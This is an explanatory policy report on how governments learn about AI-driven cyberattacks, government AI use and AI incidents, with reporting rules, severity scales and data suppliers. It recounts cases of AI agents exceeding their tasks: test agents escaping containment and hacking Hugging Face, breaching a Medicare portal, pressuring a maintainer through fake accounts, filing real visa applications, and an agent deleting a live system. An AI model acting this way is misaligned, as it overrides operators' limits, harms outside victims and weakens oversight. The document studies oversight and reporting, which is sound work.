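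**Traces in attacks** are the evidence that victims and investigators find afterwards. The most important recent example is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which described organisations in several sectors falling victim to "agentic offensive frameworks". Security professionals built this software to test their own defences, and attackers have used it against other people's systems. The most common framework was Artex. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to freely available frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Private security companies have also tracked a rise in such attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking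 rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

Resellers obtain access to closed models and sell it on, so developers record each request under the wrong customer's name. Developers could look for accounts whose traffic resembles that of many unrelated people, but they have no equivalent way to detect use of an open model on a private machine.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This means that models well behind the frontier can already do damage at scale, so governments that tracked only the strongest open-weight model would miss the cheap ones that attackers seem to prefer. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected most criminal and other threat groups to rely on commercial and open-source models in this way.

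Evidence of attacks also arrives late. The NCSC dated the rise from September but reported it eight to twelve weeks later. On November 3, officials launching its annual review had warned of a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are about slightly different things, but they suggest how quickly the official view can change.

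Investigators see only the attacks that someone detects. Today's frameworks are noisy and easy to spot, but the NCSC warned that future ones may not be. A victim's logs may also show the commands an agent sent but not which model chose them. When attackers use a closed model, its developer can supply much of the missing information. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* reports that in one campaign, a Chinese-backed group used Anthropic's Claude for 80–90% of each operation, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because the model ran on systems it could monitor.

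Developers' reports on misuse therefore give a skewed sample. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, so the reports probably understate what the most skilled attackers do. The security expert Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, expects companies' guardrails to fail in the long term because people will run smaller, cheaper open models on their own computers. If Schneier is right, a drop in misuse cases at the big developers could mean that attackers have moved to open models.

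### Traces of governments' own AI use

Governments also use models, and their dependence on a model affects how readily they can withdraw it. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the rule exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security work. Auditors have also found inventories incomplete or inaccurate. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (July 2026), Atkinson and O'Bryan tried to track government use without relying on inventories, by looking for AI-written text in documents that governments publish anyway.

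One study collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, dated 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages, judged whether AI had written each one and calculated the share of text it flagged. The 2021 documents, which predate ChatGPT, served as a check on false alarms, and their flagged share was near zero in all ten sources. By 2026, four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The average flagged share was 7% in the Chinese sources (95% range 2% to 12%) and 5% in the American ones (1% to 11%). These ranges overlap too much to show that either government uses AI more.

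The flagged share varied within each country. In China, it was 13% for the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, and 11% for the science ministry. In the American sample, the highest shares were 10% for an army journal and 8% for news from the military research agency DARPA. Releases from the White House science office showed no signal, but the 2026 sample contained only five of them.

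Officials could also evade the method by rewriting the text, and it can't yet identify which model they used or distinguish drafting from light editing. Pangram has performed best among commercial detectors in independent tests, but few of those tests covered Chinese, and Pangram helped fund the study. Most importantly for the shared picture, the method detects only writing assistance, so a ministry could use AI heavily for cyber operations or military planning without leaving any trace in its press releases.

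Even so, anyone can run the test on a rival state without its cooperation, and few other deployment measures allow that. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating it every month on a fixed set of sources and treating any change as a reason to look more closely, for example at procurement records. They worry that readers could take a rising score as proof that a rival is racing ahead.

### Privacy and aggregate data

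People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and employees paste in confidential company documents. A feed that gave governments transcripts would expose this to officials and to anyone who broke into their systems. Some people would stop asking for help with sensitive problems. An authoritarian state could use the feed to identify dissidents.

One reply is that governments need only aggregates, such as weekly agent-hours by industry or the share of agents that can act without approval. Anthropic's Clio system already analyses Claude conversations in a similar way. It uses a model to summarise each conversation and group similar ones, then discards groups with too few users because they could identify someone. Such aggregates would be enough for most of the decisions in the table, including chip exports, withdrawals and pauses inside a company.

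They work less well for finding attackers, who are too few to show up in a total. Suppose 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning attacks, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people. Sending every flagged transcript to a government would invade the privacy of about 130 innocent people for each attacker found.

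A developer already holds the transcripts, so it can narrow the list on its own and send officials the attack methods and technical traces without the conversations. Officials would have to trust the developer's search, and they would sometimes need a court order to see more. Giving them every transcript would help less than it seems, because the most skilled attackers can switch to open-weight models. Ordinary customers who stayed would also lose their privacy.

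## What has gone wrong, and how soon do governments hear of it?

During 2026, AI agents in training or testing broke into a software company, entered an Australian government portal, sent malicious code to an open-source project and filed visa applications with the US State Department. Nobody had told them to do any of this. The authorities heard about one case within days because the victim itself detected the attack. They heard about another almost three months later, after the developer had searched its old records. Hardly any of these reports was clearly required by law, because the rules in force mainly cover events that kill or injure people.

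### Four cases

Over the weekend of July 11, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

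On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own internal systems, where the agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that the two breaches were the same incident, and said so publicly the next day.

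The Australian case began earlier but became public later. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

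Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

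In the third case, a government body was running the test. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access in July when the model attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted, and it published its own account in October. Because AISI held the logs from the start, Britain did not need rules on developers' reports to find out, so the case provides little evidence of whether such rules would have worked.

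The visa applications came from a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government, and it disclosed the episode in October.

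| Case | Date of event | Who brought it to light | First government body to hear | Legal duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Weekend of July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | Law enforcement, told by Hugging Face | None in California, disputed in the EU |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Services Australia, September 10 | No dedicated AI law |
| Mythos 5 test | July | AISI | AISI, as the tester | None applied to the tester |
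| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, by October | US government, told by Anthropic | No clear federal duty |

Two more cases fit the slower pattern. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and reported it in early October. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

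### Where the time went

The prime minister's office heard of the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to log the breach and another 29 to tell Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline normally starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the 29 days. A 72-hour rule would have brought OpenAI's email forward from September 10 to August 15, when the breach would already have been 57 days old.

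The first part of the delay depends on how well the company monitors its agents, so an incident feed should record the date of detection separately from the date of the event. If the gap between the two is growing, the company's monitoring is falling behind, even if it files every report on time. The government itself caused the last part of the delay. Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but the inbox was checked only once a day.

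Delay can cause further harm. The flaw in the Medicare portal still existed on September 15, 88 days after the breach, and any other attacker who found it in that time could have used it.

### The rules, and one case run through them

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law has four categories:

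- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours from the start of 2027. But Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially the same definition, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

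The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

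After the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The instruction therefore rests on political pressure, and adds no liability for companies that stay silent or legal protection for those that report.

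The Hugging Face breach shows how differently these rules treat the same event. The dates below assume that every rule was already in force and that the clock started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Rule | Latest date for a first report | Does it cover the breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | August 4 | No, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois | July 23 | Probably not, since the definition is nearly the same |
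| EU code of practice | July 25 | Disputed |
| White House instruction | July 20 | Yes, but no law enforces it |

In the American states the case would go unreported because nobody was hurt. California's deception category comes closest to covering it, since the secrets the agents could read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. But officials would also have had to find that catastrophic risk was materially higher, and they said the case fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

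OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report is unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI may therefore have reported voluntarily to the AI Office, the only body with legal power that it notified.

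All of these deadlines would also have expired after Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16. Under a faster rule, governments would have learned whose agents were responsible, which matters for deciding whether to suspect a foreign state, but the report would not have been their first warning.

### Near misses

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios. Warning signs like these are near misses, and none of the binding rules requires developers to report them. GovAI recommends making near misses reportable and covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, which is when all four cases above happened.

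The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, opposes mandatory reporting of near misses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones and that voluntary channels suit low-severity events better. The concern about volume is justified, because if one run in a million contained something odd, a developer that reviewed a billion runs would have 1,000 reports to file.

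But the voluntary channel had existed since March 2025, when the Forum's member companies agreed to share information with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the channel was used. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements at member companies and is still exploring how to share information with governments. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems in pre-release testing. If OpenAI had circulated its early warning signs, other developers might have looked for similar incidents sooner.

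A workable compromise would be to require individual reports only when an agent gets past a technical barrier, such as a network limit, and to accept quarterly totals for milder incidents.

### What an incident record should hold

The most detailed guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, is one of its authors. The document defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. This counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

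"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker caused, for instance by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads. The jailbreak of Fable 5 in June would not count, while the visa applications probably would. The guidance also separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, though the Hugging Face attack was both.

Under the ten voluntary practices, developers would set severity criteria in advance, open a channel for reports from outsiders, preserve evidence, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the details include tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. GovAI also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, independent investigation of serious cases, and follow-up to ensure that companies carry out their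 planned fixes and that other developers learn from them.

A record built from both documents might look like this, with the Medicare breach as the example:

| Entry | What it holds | Medicare breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Event, detection, notice, and when the recipient read it | June 19, by August 12, September 10, September 11 |
| System | Checkpoint, tools and missing safeguards | Internal agent without the safeguards of public models |
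| Instruction | The task, its limits and who set them | Research medical spending |
| Actions | Steps reconstructed from logs | Ran instructions through the public reporting page, read program files, created a test file |
| Effects | Systems, data and people affected | Non-public data taken, no evidence of access to patient records |
| Controls | Which failed and which held | Monitoring missed the breach for weeks |
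| Repair | The fix, and who confirmed it | Services Australia worked on the portal from mid-September |

A company can't fill in every row on the first day. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce unreliable reports. But OpenAI later admitted that, in Australia, it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. The EU code addresses both problems with a sequence of initial, interim and final reports. The first report could give only the dates, the system, the known effects and a contact person, which is enough for a victim to start fixing the vulnerability.

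The later reports need outside scrutiny. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the warning signs from weeks before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Narrower early investigations could still publish the basic facts quickly.

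### Severity scales and rising counts

No common scale exists for grading AI incidents. The three agencies leave severity scores to future work, but suggest basing them on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, also lists evidence collection and information sharing as work still to do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

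Nuclear regulators have a model that would transfer fairly well to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale rates events from 1 to 7, and each step is meant to be about ten times as severe as the last. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and the failure of safety layers. Because failed safety layers count, an event can be rated above zero even if nobody is harmed and no radiation escapes.

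A scale for AI incidents that measured only harm would put the Medicare breach and the visa applications near the bottom, and perhaps the Hugging Face attack too. If it also rated failed safeguards, the Hugging Face attack would rank far higher, because the agents had left the test environment, taken over another company's machine and reached their own developer's secrets. Officials deciding whether to pause work inside a company would care most about the safeguard rating.

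Even with an agreed scale, officials could misread the number of reported incidents. Suppose a developer's agents work 1 million hours in a year and cause 100 control incidents, of which its monitors catch 10%. The government receives 10 reports. The next year the agents work 3 million hours and cause 150 incidents, but better monitors catch 60% of them, and the government receives 90 reports. The reported count has risen ninefold while the true rate has halved, from 100 to 50 incidents per million hours. To see this, officials would also need the agent-hours and the results of sabotage tests.

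Similarly, the misbehaviour disclosed between August and October 2026 included incidents from months earlier. The Medicare breach dated from June and the first visa applications from May. Companies had started to search their records after the Hugging Face attack. Incidents may also have become more common, but the disclosures alone aren't enough to tell.

### Detection without the developer's help

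Victims that are good at security are the fastest outside source. Hugging Face noticed thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments and correctly concluded that an autonomous agent was behind them. The other victims whose cases are known in detail did much worse. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, and the Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic that an AI model had written a tip they had received.

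Some victims also don't have to tell the government. A 2022 US law (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). In the meantime, CISA has expanded its incident form to record attackers' techniques in more detail. Such reports would help the shared picture most if victims also noted signs of an autonomous agent.

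Researchers can look for traces that nobody has reported. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave in public or semi-public sources. They give three the highest priority:

- Conversations that users post online can show a model deceiving or manipulating them. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
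- Internet address records and security certificates can show a system making unexpected connections or copying itself to new servers. Bollinger and colleagues rate this as hard for outsiders and much easier for a regulator with access to cloud companies' data.
- Comparing what an agent told its operators with what it did can reveal that it hid the extent of its work.

They also recommend watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an escaped agent needs a model to do its reasoning. This would catch an agent running on a stranger's server. It would probably have missed the Hugging Face attackers, which ran inside OpenAI's research systems and so didn't need to contact a model from outside.

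The researchers concede that open sources can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed case. Their paper came out in June, before the Hugging Face attack provided such a case. They expect the methods to work better on ordinary deployed agents that exceed their instructions. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

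The first of the three priorities is the cheapest, but it is also the least relevant to internal testing, because agents in a developer's laboratory have no users to post transcripts. Governments depend on victims, the developer and its staff to tell them about incidents involving those agents. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees who want to report. Such channels might have helped in the Australian case, in which people inside OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before the company told anyone in Australia.

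### Should companies that report be punished or protected?

The case for punishment is easy to see from the Australian government's perspective. No law clearly prescribed a penalty for OpenAI's month of silence. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which nobody can show when an agent acts on its own. Without a penalty, a company can weigh the embarrassment of reporting against the chance that nobody will find out.

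The argument for legally protecting companies that report incidents is that a frank report can be used as evidence against them. Hoefer points out that a report may show exactly what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Lawyers will then advise companies to report late and vaguely. IAPS's 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes safe harbours, which are legal provisions that shield developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI recommends piloting them.

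Aviation has had a system for reporting safety incidents for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach procedure, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it removes names before sharing them. The FAA also waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

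Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers while guaranteeing them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. A change in flying couldn't explain such a large increase, so controllers had evidently been underreporting. The increase doesn't prove that the policy made flying safer, and because the duty to report and the protections began together, we can't tell which mattered more.

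Neither system protects everyone. The American waiver excludes accidents and crimes, and airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate investigator. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on other sectors to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries. It considers thresholds for mandatory reporting together with voluntary channels, and whether a regulator or a non-regulator should run the system.

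Two features of aviation reporting would work less well for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a frontier model could come from only a handful of companies, and its details would often identify the author. The waiver also matters to pilots only because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI developers currently face so few penalties that a promise not to punish them gives them little reason to report. A safe harbour would therefore have to come with a duty to report and a substantial fine for failing to do so.

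The protection needs limits. It could cover fines for the safety failure itself but leave victims free to claim compensation, since Hugging Face and Services Australia never agreed to bear the cost of someone else's test. It could also lapse if a company knew of an incident and did not report it within, say, 72 hours. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case by August 15.

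One drawback of starting that clock at detection is that it never starts for a company that doesn't search its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs, and a harsh penalty for old incidents would have discouraged that search. A safe harbour should cover old incidents that a company finds by looking for them, provided it then reports them on time.

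## Who would supply the data, and who would run the picture?

Developers hold most of the data that a shared picture needs, and no law in the United States or Europe requires them to give a government regular figures on compute use, internal agents or research automation. California and the EU do require them to disclose safety plans and some risk assessments. Cloud companies, chip makers, testers, intelligence agencies, company insiders and outside researchers hold other data. There are at least five competing ideas in Washington about who should assemble it all. The US body with the most testing experience, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has a $10 million budget and no permanent director.

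### The suppliers

Only a developer knows which checkpoints it has trained, what its staff and agents do with them and how it divides its chips. It already keeps much of this in internal records, so reporting it regularly would mostly take staff time. Its motive to slant the figures depends on who reads them, because it wants investors to believe it is ahead and regulators to believe its risks are under control. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors, but leaving a figure out often breaks neither law.

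Developers also watch one another. OpenAI's memo to its investors is still a main source on Anthropic's computing power. A rival has good reason to exaggerate, so officials should treat such claims as grounds for asking questions.

Cloud and data-centre operators meter chips and electricity to bill their customers. If a developer left a rented cluster out of its compute statement, the operator would still have the invoices. Operators usually can't see what customers run on the chips. Governments get little of the metering data. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report any who trained a large model, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. The EU makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use once a year, but not the use of individual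 tenants.

The biggest operators also own stakes in the developers they host. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If a government paused a customer's work, the operator could lose rent and the value of its stake. Amazon still told officials about the flaw in Fable 5, so a conflict of interest doesn't always stop an operator from reporting a problem.

Chip makers know how many chips they have shipped and who bought them first, but they lose sales if they question buyers too closely. Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter, and exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced chips to China. Customs officers see declarations, which smugglers can falsify. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by replacing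 Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's fleet, but it includes only smuggling that officials detected.

Evaluators are the only suppliers with results for rival models tested in the same way. They get access through agreements that developers can end, so evaluators who want to see the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in the US in August 2024, giving the Commerce Department's testers access to major new models before and after release. Government testers also answer to politicians. CAISI, the department's testing center, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

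Intelligence agencies know what hostile states and criminals are trying to do, and they are the most likely source on unreleased Chinese models. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to track rivals' compute, research, movements of skilled staff and strategic thinking about AI. Agencies protect their sources, so they may share a conclusion without the evidence. They also suffer more from missing an attack than from raising a false alarm, so they may overstate threats.

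Insiders can reveal what a company left out. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who noticed while repairing a server that agents had reached the open internet probably would not, and neither would a contractor. Other California laws protect employees who report crimes and other legal violations, but much of what governments want to know about internal models involves legal activity.

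California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and from 2027 its attorney general will publish a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An insider may have a grudge or see only one team's work, so one report can justify an inquiry but is rarely enough to settle it.

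Outside trackers such as Epoch AI work mainly from public information and apply the same method to every company, and no developer can edit their estimates. These trackers have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch AI didn't mention the funding when it first published the benchmark in November 2024, and later conceded that it should have been more open.

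| Supplier | What only it knows | What it already provides | Duty to provide it | Motive to shade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Internal models, agents' logs, division of compute | Safety plans, test results, occasional usage figures | Partial, in California and the EU | Look strong to investors and safe to regulators |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Chips rented and power used by each customer | Financial accounts, some energy reports | Almost none on AI customers | Protect customers and their own stakes in them |
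| Chip makers and customs | First buyer and declared destination | Quarterly revenue, licence applications, export declarations | Securities, export and customs law | Chip makers want sales; smugglers falsify papers |
| Evaluators | Rival models' results under equal conditions | Some published reports, private feedback | Contracts only | Keep access, or please officials |
| Intelligence agencies | Attackers' plans, foreign unreleased models | Classified assessments, some public warnings | To their own governments | Protect sources, avoid blame for a missed attack |
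| Whistleblowers | What the company left out | Irregular reports | None, with partial protection | Grievance, or a narrow view |
| Outside trackers | Nothing secret, but comparable estimates | Public databases | None | Funding and attention |

### What developers must already disclose

Apart from incident reporting, these are the rules that require or invite developers to disclose information. California's law and the EU's rules are in force, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

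| Rule | What it makes visible | To whom | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Public | Framework reviewed yearly, changes published within 30 days; a report with each release |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | Registration and safety framework | State, public | Continuing duty from 2027 |
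| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework and an independent audit | Public for the framework, auditor for company records | Audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework and a detailed report on each model | European Commission's AI Office | At release, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Cyber capabilities of an unreleased model | National Security Agency (NSA) and other federal agencies | Once per model, if the developer volunteers |

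SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their models' parameters from theft and manage internal use. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must say what kind of information they removed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

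In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reviewed the implementation of California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks must be and how to sort incoming incident information. The review concludes that California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and respond to AI that could fully automate AI research.

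So far, oversight relies more on trust than on verification. Companies write the frameworks and summaries, and SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model to reduce it. SB 53 was a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill much narrower and very light-touch. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

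Defenders of the light approach expect the technology to change faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for that reason. The drawback for a shared picture is that prose written separately by each company doesn't give officials an indicator they can compare between companies or track from month to month.

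Compute thresholds leave another gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models would have fallen below SB 53's threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions.

California has also passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 sets up state-approved verification organisations, with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations that would go further (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework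 is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and disclose more about research automation, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down. These proposals need legislation, and Moses writes that ordinary California bills take effect the following January unless two-thirds of lawmakers support an urgency clause. The US Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, including California's.

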